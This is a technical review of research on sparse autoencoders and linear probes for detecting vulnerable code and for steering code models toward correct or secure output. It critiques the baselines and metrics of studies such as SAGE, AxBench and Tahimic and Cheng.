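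The researchers did not train a classifier directly on the activation vectors, which would have been the most important baseline. The advantage may therefore come from Gemma 2B and not from the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing a classifier trained on SAE features with one trained on activations whenever the target is known in advance, and giving both the same information.

To test transfer, the researchers trained on one dataset, tested on another and calculated

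shift = (F1 on the new dataset − F1 on the original dataset) / F1 on the original dataset

For example, a drop from 0.89 to 0.67 is a shift of about −25%. In most combinations, the forests' scores dropped about as much as those of the fine-tuned transformers, but forests based on GPT-2 Small lost more when moved to HumanEval. The measure favours weak classifiers, since one that labels everything buggy scores 0.67 on every balanced dataset and so has a shift of zero.

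### Signal submersion

*SAGE* (2026) describes a larger system, built on a claim about how models lose track of vulnerabilities. The researchers call it *signal submersion*: a model represents a vulnerability internally, but much larger parts of the activation vector overwhelm it. For each layer, they define

s = mean of a over all examples

v = mean of a over vulnerable examples − mean of a over safe examples

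so v is the mean-difference direction with its sign reversed. They then split each activation vector into

a = s + αv + r, where α = (a − s) · v / |v|²

and r is everything that neither s nor v accounts for. They track v from layer to layer with a magnitude ratio and a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

ρ = |v| / |s|

SNR = (μ_vulnerable − μ_safe)² / (σ²_vulnerable + σ²_safe)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of how far the vectors in each group extend along v. In the four models tested, ρ was below 5% in the deeper layers, while the SNR peaked in the middle layers. The researchers attribute this to attention, which mixes information from a few vulnerable tokens with that from many harmless ones.

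A small ρ does not by itself prevent a linear classifier from working, because the vector s is the same for every example and the classifier's offset can cancel it. Suppose the safe functions lie close to (100, 0) and the vulnerable ones close to (100, 1), with a typical variation of 0.1. Then ρ is only 1%, but a threshold of 0.5 on the second coordinate classifies almost all of them correctly.

The SNR is more informative because it compares the distance between the groups with the variation inside them. Its fall in later layers fits the finding by Melo and colleagues that a mean-difference direction ordered fewer pairs of C programs correctly in layer 27 than in earlier layers. But information about the flaw may still be present in later layers at the vulnerable line. The researchers measured only the vector at the last token of each function, which is often a closing bracket, and in later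 layers this vector mostly serves to predict what comes next.

### A dictionary trained with labels

SAGE takes the vector at the last token from an unmodified model. For each layer, it trains a JumpReLU SAE together with a linear classifier that uses the latents, by minimising

L = |a − â|² + λS + γC

S approximates the share of active latents. C is the classifier's error on the labels, with extra weight for the rarer class. The researchers set λ to 0.5 and γ to 1.

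Training an ordinary SAE does little to preserve a faint, rare signal, because dropping it barely changes the reconstruction error. With C in the loss, misclassified functions also affect the encoder's weights, so training can preserve a faint signal if it helps predict the labels. But the resulting dictionary no longer shows how the model itself divides up code. A latent may separate vulnerable from safe functions because the SAE was trained on the labels, even if the model has no corresponding concept.

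Training is fast because the researchers only have to compute the model's activations once. It took 2.6 hours for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 13.6 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. A linear probe is fast to train for the same reason.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The test set from BigVul, a collection of C and C++ functions, has about 17 safe functions for each vulnerable one. The reported precision and recall of SAGE with CodeLlama-7B, a code model from Meta, imply the following counts:

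| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 821 (TP) | 234 (FN) |
| Safe functions | 180 (FP) | 17,629 (TN) |

The accuracy is 97.8%, but this is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that never flags anything reaches 94.4%. The researchers therefore rely mainly on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between the detector's answers and the labels when both are written as 0 or 1:

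MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For these counts,

MCC = (821 × 17,629 − 180 × 234) / √(1,001 × 1,055 × 17,809 × 17,863) ≈ 0.79

A perfect detector has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, random answers score about 0, and a detector that is always wrong scores −1. For a detector that never flags anything, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. The MCC is high only if the detector finds most vulnerable functions and most of its alarms are correct.

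### What produces the gain on BigVul

The researchers compared SAGE with simpler methods on the same model and data. The table below shows each method's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of vulnerable functions it flags and the share of safe functions it does not flag.

| Method (CodeLlama-7B, BigVul) | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the model | 10.9% | 90.3% | 72.0% | 0.21 |
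| Linear probe | 25.3% | 76.9% | 81.7% | 0.39 |
| SAE trained without labels | 74.6% | 55.5% | 77.2% | 0.63 |
| Full SAGE | 82.0% | 77.8% | 88.4% | 0.79 |

Each step brings a large improvement in MCC, but the linear probe has higher balanced accuracy than the SAE trained without labels. The probe finds more vulnerable functions but raises about 2,400 false alarms, compared with about 200 for the SAE. Some of this difference may come from where each method's threshold lies. The training set has equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, so the probe will tend to flag too many when only one function in 18 is vulnerable. A higher threshold would raise its precision but lower its recall. The AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, would show which method separates the functions better, but the researchers do not report it. They also do not say whether the probe, like SAGE, used its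 best layer.

Full SAGE beats the linear probe on every measure in the table, but this does not show that sparsity or reconstruction is responsible. Each latent applies a threshold, so a linear classifier on the latents is a non-linear classifier on the activation vector. Suppose vulnerable functions lie at both ends of some direction and safe ones in the middle. No linear probe can separate them along that direction, but a classifier using two latents that respond to opposite ends can, and so can a neural network with two hidden units and no sparsity or reconstruction objective.

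A fair test would train the same network on the labels alone, with no reconstruction or sparsity term. The comparison includes neither this network nor any other plain non-linear classifier on the activations. The researchers varied λ and found the best result at 0.5, which suggests that sparsity helps somewhat. The version trained without labels is also evidence that the SAE's structure is useful on BigVul, though it too has the advantage of being non-linear.

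Fine-tuning is a weak baseline here because the method behind its score processes at most 512 tokens, and many functions are longer. ReVD, which trains a model further on preferred answers and generated reasoning, reached an MCC of 0.67 with Mistral-7B. SAGE reached 0.72 with the same model, so its lead over ReVD is much smaller than its lead over fine-tuning.

### More latents than training examples

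CodeLlama-7B's activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and SAGE uses 16 times as many latents, or 65,536. The BigVul training set provides one vector for each of its 16,296 functions, so there are about four latents per training example. The encoder and decoder together have about 537 million weights, or roughly 33,000 per function. PrimeVul has 9,157 training functions, so there are about seven latents per example.

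A dictionary this large could in principle give every training vector its own latent, which would reconstruct the data well without separating any concepts. Training also stops after about 640 updates, whereas Bricken and colleagues used a million. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes an OpenAI dictionary with 512,000 latents that was trained on 136 billion tokens. Korznikov and colleagues showed in tests on artificial data that good reconstruction does not guarantee that the latents match real features, even with plenty of training data.

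SAGE does well on 18,864 BigVul functions outside its training set, and the researchers had removed training functions that were too similar to these. It has therefore learned something that separates vulnerable functions from others in new data, rather than just memorising its training set. But a classifier can be useful without consisting of separate concepts, so the claim that SAGE "disentangles" vulnerability signals needs separate evidence.

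In one test, the researchers kept only the latents that were active on vulnerable functions and not on safe ones. About 220 of these were enough for 95% of the full performance. This shows that the information is concentrated in a small part of the dictionary, as expected after training latents to predict the label. They did not describe what the individual latents respond to or test them on counterexamples. Some might represent unchecked copies, and others the coding style of a project with many reported vulnerabilities.

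Function length is another possible cue, as it was for the attention heads Al Atiiq and colleagues studied in Gemma-2-2b. The SAGE experiments do not control for it.

### Much lower scores on PrimeVul and PreciseBugs

On PrimeVul, SAGE's reported MCC with CodeLlama-7B falls to 0.24, but its precision of 17.9% and recall of 32.4% imply about 0.22, which is in line with the other three models. At that precision and recall, SAGE finds about 178 of the 549 vulnerable functions in the test set of 24,788 and raises about 820 false alarms.

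Vulnerable functions are rarer in this test, at one for every 44 safe ones, but this explains little of the fall. A detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate as SAGE on BigVul would still have an MCC of about 0.70 at this ratio. The researchers trained a new version of SAGE for each dataset, so transfer doesn't explain the fall either. PrimeVul has fewer training functions, and BigVul may contain patterns that make its vulnerable functions easier to recognise.

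The advantage over simpler methods also shrinks:

| Method (CodeLlama-7B, PrimeVul) | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 72.7% | 0.15 |
| SAE trained without labels | 62.7% | 0.18 |
| SAGE with the average over all tokens | 69.9% | 0.22 |
| Full SAGE, last token | 64.5% | 0.22 (reported as 0.24) |

Averaging over all tokens works as well as using only the last token, which the researchers chose because they expected averaging to dilute the signal. The linear probe has the highest balanced accuracy in all four models. Someone who can tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing vulnerabilities might therefore prefer the probe.

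PreciseBugs is harder still. It contains whole files in 13 languages, averaging about 13,700 tokens. For long files, the researchers selected a window of 4,096 tokens around the known location of the bug or its fix, which someone looking for unknown vulnerabilities would not have. Even with this help, the best MCC was 0.12, using Llama-3.1-8B. About 25% of the flagged files were vulnerable, compared with about 20% of all files.

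The 318% improvement that the paper reports here is an increase from 0.028 for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest competing method, to 0.118 for SAGE. A large percentage gain over a score near zero can still leave a poor detector. The same applies to the 12.7-fold increase in SNR that SAGE achieved on PreciseBugs with CodeLlama-7B. For example, if the SNR rises from 0.01 to 0.127 and both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, balanced accuracy at the best threshold rises only from about 53% to about 60%. SAGE's actual balanced accuracy with this model was 54.8%.

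The comparison with the linear probe on PreciseBugs is unreliable because the methods seem to have been tested on different sets of files. One variant flagged every file and had a precision of 16.8%, so 16.8% of its test files were vulnerable. For full SAGE and the competing systems, about 19.5% of the test files were vulnerable. The probe also labelled nearly every file safe and had a recall of only 2% to 6%, which suggests that its threshold was badly placed.

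The researchers attribute the low scores to attacks that did not appear in the models' training, and describe the test as a simulation of unknown vulnerabilities. The test files date from after January 2023, later than CodeLlama's training data. But Llama-3.1-8B came out in July 2024 and could have been trained on some of them.

The researchers also conclude that SAGE has learned universal features of defects, because it works across programming languages. The evidence for the less common languages is very limited. The Kotlin test set has only six files, one of them vulnerable, and the researchers advise caution about sets this small.

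### How sparse latents compare with ordinary probes

Work on other subjects suggests that a strong baseline would reduce the advantage of sparse latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. The probes were linear classifiers on the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The paper compared them with five methods that used the activation vectors directly, including a linear probe, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines decision trees.

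The researchers used validation data to pick the best method for each task, so that test results didn't influence the choice. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The probes also gave no overall advantage when there were few training examples, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong, all of which are common in vulnerability detection.

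The result depends on how the probe combines tokens. When every method used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes instead used each latent's highest activation across all tokens, they won on 19.6%. Using the highest activation makes sense for attributes that appear at one place in a text, as many vulnerabilities do in a program. But the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to to the baselines. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

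SAGE tested max-pooling over tokens, which did badly, with an MCC of 0.34 on BigVul. However, it took the maximum of each coordinate of the activation vector before applying the SAE. Single coordinates have no particular meaning, so the resulting vector combines values from unrelated tokens. Encoding every token first and then taking each latent's maximum would be a better test of max-pooling.

SAE probes were also less robust to changes in the data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 in their French translations. Using more latents improved the probes, but a detector that depends on 128 latents is harder to explain than one that depends on a few.

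*SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares linear probes with SAEs on artificial data in which the true features are known. This addresses the possible objection that a probe can fit any label, whereas an SAE can only help if the model has the concept. Probes identified the true features with an average F1 score of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The probe test covered only the most common features, so it doesn't show how the methods compare on rare ones.

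Other evidence favours SAEs. Tillman and Mossing tested probes on a version of GPT-4o, using tasks such as detecting harassment and false answers. Probes that used each latent's highest activation did better than probes on the raw activations. Their dictionary was much larger than those in the Java study and had additional training on chat conversations, though not on data chosen for these tasks. A large dictionary trained on code might also do better, but the result would need checking against a probe that learns which tokens matter.

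In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on probes they had trained to detect harmful requests. On new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, the linear probes worked well and the SAE probes did worse. This and other negative results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

In reply, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, because using fewer concepts does not necessarily make a classifier generalise better. He considers it a fairer test to let people remove latents they can see are irrelevant, which an ordinary probe doesn't allow. In the Java study, for example, a researcher could remove the latents for `if` and `null`, retrain the forest and see how much of its accuracy remains. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar approach,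 with a language model choosing the latents, and it raised the AUROC on changed data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, far less than the SAE probes had lost.

Latents can also help find errors in the labels. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one latent's predictions often differed from labels that turned out to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than a linear probe trained on the original labels. Checking the sentences where the probe's predictions differed from the labels also revealed the errors, so the SAE was not essential.

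### Asking a model directly

The SAGE researchers also gave the test functions to three frontier models from late 2025 and simply asked whether they were vulnerable. These are the MCC scores, with those of SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B for comparison:

| Model | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
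| SAGE with Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

SAGE clearly leads on BigVul, but unlike the frontier models, it was trained on thousands of labelled functions from that dataset. On PrimeVul, Claude Opus 4.5 found 85% of the vulnerable functions and had a balanced accuracy of 73.7%, compared with 64.4% for SAGE. Claude scored lower than SAGE on MCC because more than 95% of its alarms were false. A model given one function in isolation often lacks the information to determine whether the calling code has already checked the input, so it may reasonably flag a risk in a function that isn't labelled vulnerable.

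The researchers conclude that larger models miss subtle vulnerabilities because they focus on what the code does in general. Their evidence on size comes from two older families of open models, where fine-tuning brought little improvement between 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. This is weak support for a claim about frontier models, because newer models have replaced all three in the table, and agents can now read the surrounding project and run the code. Sun and colleagues found that coding agents succeeded at reviewing their own vulnerable code, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to notice vulnerabilities. However, their test did not count false alarms on safe code, so its results cannot be compared directly with an MCC.

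Tillman and Mossing's *prompted probing* combines asking a model a question with probing its activations. The model receives the text and a question about it, and a linear probe uses the activation vector at the point where the answer would begin. On their tasks, this needed fewer labelled examples than ordinary probing, and they recommend it whenever enough compute is available. For code, the question could be "Does this function contain a vulnerability?" The method doesn't need a dictionary, but it requires another pass through the model for each function.

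## Steering code generation through sparse features

A detector can warn about vulnerable code. To prevent the model from writing it, researchers can try changing latents during generation. Mean-difference directions already make generated code somewhat safer, so latents are worth using only if they work better or do less damage.

### Three ways to change a latent

The simplest intervention is ordinary steering with the latent's decoder direction, which adds αdᵢ to the activation vector at every token. Another is clamping, as in the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, which fixes the latent at a chosen value c by adding (c − fᵢ)dᵢ. Setting the latent to zero is the case c = 0, which subtracts fᵢdᵢ. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 at one token and 0 at another. The interventions then change the activation vectors as follows:

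| Intervention | Where the latent is at 2 | Where the latent is at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5dᵢ | +5dᵢ | +5dᵢ |
| Fix at 5 | +3dᵢ | +5dᵢ |
| Set to zero | −2dᵢ | no change |
| Add −2dᵢ | −2dᵢ | −2dᵢ |

Setting the latent to zero and adding −2dᵢ have the same effect at the first token. At the second, adding −2dᵢ is equivalent to giving the latent a negative activation, which it can never have. Setting the latent to zero avoids this, but has no effect where the latent is inactive.

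None of these interventions touches the reconstruction error e = a − â. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, get the same result by a longer route. They edit the latent, decode the edited list and add e back. If a researcher leaves out that last step, the model continues from

â + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ = a − e + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

and loses e at every token, even where the latent already had the value c. This can do a lot of harm, since GPT-4 predicted text much worse when it had to use its SAE's reconstructions. A researcher could then blame the latent for broken programs that the dictionary caused. Running the model on unedited reconstructions would reveal the mistake.

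Keeping the error has a drawback too, because any part of the concept that the dictionary failed to capture is still in e. Another latent may also have absorbed another part of it. So if setting an "unsafe code" latent to zero changes nothing, the model may still be using the concept.

Setting latent i to c also doesn't guarantee that it will read c afterward. If the SAE encodes the edited vector again, the latent's reading changes by (c − fᵢ)(wᵢ · dᵢ), where wᵢ is its encoder direction. This equals the intended change, c − fᵢ, only if the dot product is exactly 1. The readings of other latents also change if their encoder directions overlap with dᵢ, so a large edit to one latent changes many others.

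### Choosing the layer and the strength

A steering strength that suits one model can be far too weak or too strong for another. *Many Repairs, One Direction*, which uses mean-difference methods to steer five models towards secure cryptographic code, therefore measures strength in units of σ, the typical distance of a program's activation vector from the average. At the layers it uses, σ is 1.45 for its Llama model and 17.58 for Qwen-Coder. Adding a direction of length one with α = 5 would shift activations by about 3.4σ in the Llama model and 0.3σ in Qwen-Coder.

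Each model's layer was chosen by its AUROC score on the paper's own program pairs, and all the chosen layers are near the middle of their models. With steering at 1σ, the share of outputs that were both secure and structurally valid (they parse or compile and make the required calls) rose in every model, by 2.3 to 9.7 percentage points. Increasing the steering from 1σ to 2σ lowered that share in four of the five models.

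Researchers usually try several steering strengths and keep the best. This is reasonable if they choose the strength on tasks separate from the test tasks and count the harm steering does as well as the benefit. The main study of latents in code generation used separate tasks but did not count the harm.

### Steering towards correct code

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng studied the base version of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope dictionaries for all 26 layers. They used MBPP, a benchmark of about 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt contained a problem description, three test cases and a line to prompt the solution. They counted a program as correct if it passed all three tests, and 29.9% did. They used half of the problems to select latents, 10% to set thresholds and strengths, and 40% for the final measurements.

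They recorded the latents at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. They discarded latents that were active on more than 2% of a general text sample, then ranked the others in two ways. For predicting errors, they used a t-statistic:

t = (μ_wrong − μ_correct) / √(σ²_wrong/N_wrong + σ²_correct/N_correct)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's non-zero activations, and N is the number of programs. For steering, they wanted latents that behave like switches, so they used a separation score:

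s = share of correct programs with the latent active − share of wrong programs with the latent active

Reversing the signs gives the equivalent scores for correct predictions and for steering towards wrong code. In each case they took the latent with the highest score in any layer:

| Purpose | Layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict correct code | 16 | t = 5.09 |
| Predict wrong code | 19 | t = 5.68 |
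| Steer towards correct code | 16 | s = 0.221 |
| Steer towards wrong code | 25 | s = 0.201 |

About 70% of the programs were wrong, so flagging every program as wrong would give an F1 score of 0.824. The error-predicting latent, which Tahimic and Cheng call reliable, scored 0.821. Its reported precision and recall imply that it flagged about 381 of 388 programs, including 113 of the 116 correct ones. The latent that predicts correct code scored 0.504, compared with 0.460 for calling every program correct. Both latents had an AUROC of about 0.6. The difference between their F1 scores mostly reflects how many programs were wrong, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that the model represents errors but has no matching representation of correctness.

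The predictor latents may represent how hard the problem is rather than anything about the program. The activation vector at the end of the prompt depends only on the prompt, and the model gave exactly one answer to each problem because it always picked the most likely token. A latent that tracks difficulty could therefore separate right answers from wrong ones.

### More programs broken than fixed

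Tahimic and Cheng steered towards correct code by adding the layer 16 latent with α = 29. They had chosen this strength to fix as many wrong programs as possible, without accounting for the correct programs it broke. Steering fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. These percentages match 11 of 272 and 17 of 116, so the number of working programs fell from 116 to 110.

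The researchers also removed directions from the model permanently, by editing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W ← W − (the part of W's output along dᵢ)

This is more drastic than setting a latent to zero, because it removes everything the model writes along dᵢ, including contributions from other latents that overlap with it. As a control, they removed the direction of a latent in layer 1 that was equally active for correct and wrong programs. Converted to programs, the results are:

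| Intervention | Fixed, of 272 wrong | Broken, of 116 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Add the latent for correct code | 11 | 17 |
| Remove the latent for correct code | | 97 |
| Remove the latent for wrong code | 6 | |
| Remove the control latent | 15 | 22 |

Removing the latent for correct code broke far more programs than removing the control, so the latent clearly matters for code generation. But the damaged answers were mostly comments or empty strings, and the latent makes spaces, tabs and comment marks more likely. It may therefore represent something like "code starts here", which a model needs to write any code, whether correct or not.

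Removing an arbitrary direction fixed 15 programs, more than steering did, which also makes the steering fixes less impressive. Some wrong answers are probably close calls that almost any disturbance can change. The paper reports that the steering fixes are statistically significant, but an unsteered model that always gives the same answer cannot fix anything. The steering control also used the layer 1 latent, whose effect passes through 15 more layers than the layer 16 latent's, so the two are not well matched.

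Steering towards wrong code failed more plainly. The search selected α = 287, about ten times as strong, and the model wrote strings of the digit 8. The latent turned out to favour tokens for "eight".

Steering also changed the model's attention at the last prompt token. The share of attention on the test cases rose by 14.6 percentage points with steering towards correct code and fell by 12.7 with steering towards wrong code, while attention to the problem description fell in both cases. Tahimic and Cheng infer that good solutions depend more on the test cases than on the description, and recommend writing prompts accordingly. This inference goes too far, since the two interventions used different layers and very different strengths, and steering towards correct code lowered the number of working programs overall. The tests also contain the name and arguments of the required function, which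 the model has to copy whether or not it understands the problem. Removing the tests or the description from the prompt would test the inference more directly.

Steering with the same latents still fixed 2.93% of wrong programs in the chat version of the model. This is mildly encouraging for researchers who have only base-model dictionaries.

The paper suggests steering only when the error predictor predicts an error. With a perfect predictor, this would keep the 11 fixes and avoid the 17 failures, but the actual predictor would leave only 3 of the 116 correct programs unsteered, so the result would hardly differ from steering every time.

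### How far correctness resembles security

Correctness is the property closest to security for which researchers have tested individual SAE latents in this much detail. Both are properties of a whole program, a model can achieve either in many ways, and running the program gives evidence about both. Steering a model toward a topic such as coffee is much easier, because the model only has to mention it.

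Steering may work better for security. Adding a direction cannot give a model the ability to solve a problem, but models can often avoid a vulnerability already and may only need a prompt that asks for secure code. Secure and vulnerable code can also differ by only a few tokens, such as a placeholder in a query, so a small change to the activations could be enough.

Other differences make security harder to steer for than correctness. MBPP prompts include tests that show what a correct program does, whereas ordinary coding requests rarely describe what an attacker might try. Security steering also has to preserve correctness, so a method that broke 15% of working programs would need large security gains to justify its use. The security and correctness directions are nearly at right angles in Llama 3.1, so success or failure in steering one is weak evidence about the other.

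### Direct tests on secure code

The nearest direct test used thea, a tool that El Husseini, Izza and colleagues (2026) applied to Llama 3.1 in *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming*. According to *Many Repairs, One Direction*, thea identifies SAE latents related to vulnerabilities. When the model starts to use a representation that leads to vulnerable code, the tool changes that representation.

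On CyberSecEval, a benchmark for insecure code, the interventions improved security by around 15% across 30 types of vulnerability. They reduced buffer overflows by 43% and SQL injection by 30%, but the use of weak random number generators by only 11%. For weaknesses that the interventions cannot prevent, El Husseini and colleagues propose using the same representations to warn the user. The researchers also report that the interventions did not make the model worse in other ways.

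These promising results suggest that the model uses the representations while it writes, but they don't show that a dictionary was necessary. *a steering vector for sql injection vulnerabilities in phi 1*, an online write-up, describes a vector taken directly from the residual stream of the small model Phi-1.5 that nudged it towards safer queries in several programming languages. DuoSteer and SCS-Code also improve security with mean differences alone. No published experiment appears to compare SAE steering with a mean-difference direction on the same secure-coding benchmark, so the best evidence about which method works better comes from other subjects.

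### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on a large scale, using the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. The SAE method steered with the latent whose description supplied the concept. The supervised methods, including mean difference, learned from 144 labeled examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

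The steered model answered general instructions, and another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a 0 on any question makes the overall score 0. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and measured the result on the other half.

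Prompting was the best steering method, followed by fine-tuning. The SAEs did worse than mean difference at both steering and detecting concepts, even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own latents. ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both tasks, came close to prompting and fine-tuning.

Wrong latent descriptions may partly explain the SAE's lower score on AxBench. An SAE loses points when a mislabelled latent steers towards something else, while mean difference learns the described concept from examples, so AxBench tests the descriptions together with the latents. It also tests whether steering can bring a concept into the model's answer, but secure coding often requires keeping something out. Wu and colleagues cite a more favourable result for that kind of task. Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, and no competing method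 offered a better balance between control and side effects.

### Better labels for the same latents

Jørgensen and Hansen tested the excuse by replacing the descriptions. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they checked whether the latent was active on a large enough share of a post's tokens, and how well this predicted the tag. Their score is a modified F1:

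F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. With their settings, w is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts, so a false positive counts about ten times as much as a false negative. This favours latents with high specificity. They also required a minimum number of posts per tag and some sign that the latent affects the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

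In Gemma-2-9B, latents selected this way scored far better than those in the original AxBench results. On several forums they performed as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting still scored higher overall, although its lead in the concept rating alone mostly disappeared. Dropping the check on the latent's effect made little difference, so a latent that matched a topic well usually influenced it too.

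The study gives good evidence that bad descriptions made SAEs perform worse, but weaker evidence that SAEs match fine-tuning. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, and the new labels are simpler. Prompting also improved with the new labels, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the concepts that a latent matched best, and tuned the strength separately for each one. They did not rerun mean difference on the new labels, so the comparison that matters most for security is still missing.

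Some researchers describe steering as a form of controlled damage and consider it more useful in research than in products. To steer code generation, researchers could match latents to CWE labels on programs. The labeled programs would have to contain the flaw, since a latent that matches posts tagged "SQL injection" might only make the model discuss SQL injection, not write code that is vulnerable to it.

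### Choosing latents by information

A label can also be unnecessary. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, selects latents by how much their activity reveals about which of two datasets a token came from. If a latent is active at a rate of p in one dataset and q in the other, this information is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

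where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. Suppose one latent is active on 10% of tokens in secure code and never in insecure code, while another is active on 55% and 45%. The difference in rates is 10 points for both, but j is 0.052 bits for the first and 0.007 for the second. A separation score like the one in the correctness study would rank them equally.

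The method then builds a combination of latents, adding one at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder and decoder to estimate how adding each latent would change the activity of all latents, and adds the latent that should bring the model closest to the target dataset. It skips latents that would move the model too far from a reference set of normal text.

Morise steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write discussion questions of seven kinds, such as questions about causes or alternatives, without naming the kind in the prompt. A second model judged the results. At the best steering strength, over 90% of the questions were of the intended kind for four kinds, and 60% to 70% for the other three. The method beat an earlier SAE-based method on six kinds and a direct instruction on five. As usual, steering too strongly made the text less fluent.

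This suggests that combinations of latents can sometimes do better than a prompt, contrary to the ranking in AxBench. The figures are the best results over several strengths on the same 200 topics, which favours methods with more settings to try. Each kind of question had at least 10,000 examples, enough to make a plain mean-difference direction a natural baseline, but Morise compares the method only with the earlier SAE method and the prompt.

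### Latents that predict errors without causing them

All these selection methods start from an association, which need not be causal. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) examined the difference between association and causation on eight multiple-choice datasets with two Gemma 3 models. Combinations of latents predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. The researchers then removed latents that depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt's wording, the order of the options or superficial properties of the text.

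For the remaining latents, they estimated the direct effect on the choice between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one:

effect = fᵢdᵢ · (u_correct − u_wrong)

where u is the direction that raises the score of an answer's letter. If dᵢ is at right angles to the difference, the latent can be active on every wrong answer and still have no direct influence on the choice. It could have an indirect influence through later layers, so this is only a first filter. It left 55 latents.

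The researchers set each of these latents to zero, to its average or to a higher value. Doing so in the question or the answer options corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, somewhat more than the 0.058% corrected with random latents. Across about 41,000 interventions, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. The direction of the effect also changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers.

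A competing selection method found latents that predicted errors slightly better and shifted the scores much more. These latents corrected 5 answers but made 9 correct ones wrong. About 95% of them had failed the checks for superficial cues. A latent that predicts errors may therefore have no effect on the answer, or may change it without improving it.

The interventions changed one latent at a time, mostly by modest amounts, so changing several together might correct more. But the pattern agrees with what Yan and Yao found for attention heads, where how accurately a head predicted security had almost no relation to its causal effect. A latent for "beginner's tutorial" might predict SQL injection well because tutorials often build queries by joining strings. Turning it down could make the code look more professional without changing the query.

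### An experiment that would settle the comparison

A fair test for security would give mean-difference steering and sparse-feature steering the same contrastive pairs from one model with a public dictionary, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Some runs would add the mean-difference direction. Others would use either the single latent that best separates the pairs or a combination of latents chosen by their causal effect on training tasks. All runs would use the same layer, the same range of strengths in units of σ, and equal tuning effort.

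A mean-difference direction can mix security with unrelated concepts, such as "has an error message". With an SAE's dictionary, a researcher could remove the unrelated parts before steering. An experiment should test whether the cleaned direction prevents as many vulnerabilities as the original and breaks fewer programs. If it did, the SAE would have added something that labelled pairs alone did not provide.

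The experiment would need a security prompt as a baseline, since prompting performed best in AxBench, although Yan and Yao report that DuoSteer beat both prompting and fine-tuning. It would also need two controls: random latents that change the activation vector by the same amount, and latents picked in the same way from a partly random dictionary. Wendlinger and colleagues found that pushing a model towards insecure answers is easier than pushing it towards secure ones, so it would not be enough to produce a vulnerability on demand. It would also not be enough to turn down a latent for unsafe code and observe that the model behaves differently.

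The main measure should be the share of generated programs that both work and are secure, as judged by unit tests and attacks on the running program. Evaluations should also report how many programs steering fixes and how many it breaks. Existing benchmarks are rather small for comparing methods this way. If two methods have different outcomes on 10% of tasks, and one scores three percentage points higher on the main measure, an experiment needs about 860 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. CodeGuard+ has 91 tasks and CWEval has 119. Generating several programs per task would help, though less than adding new tasks.

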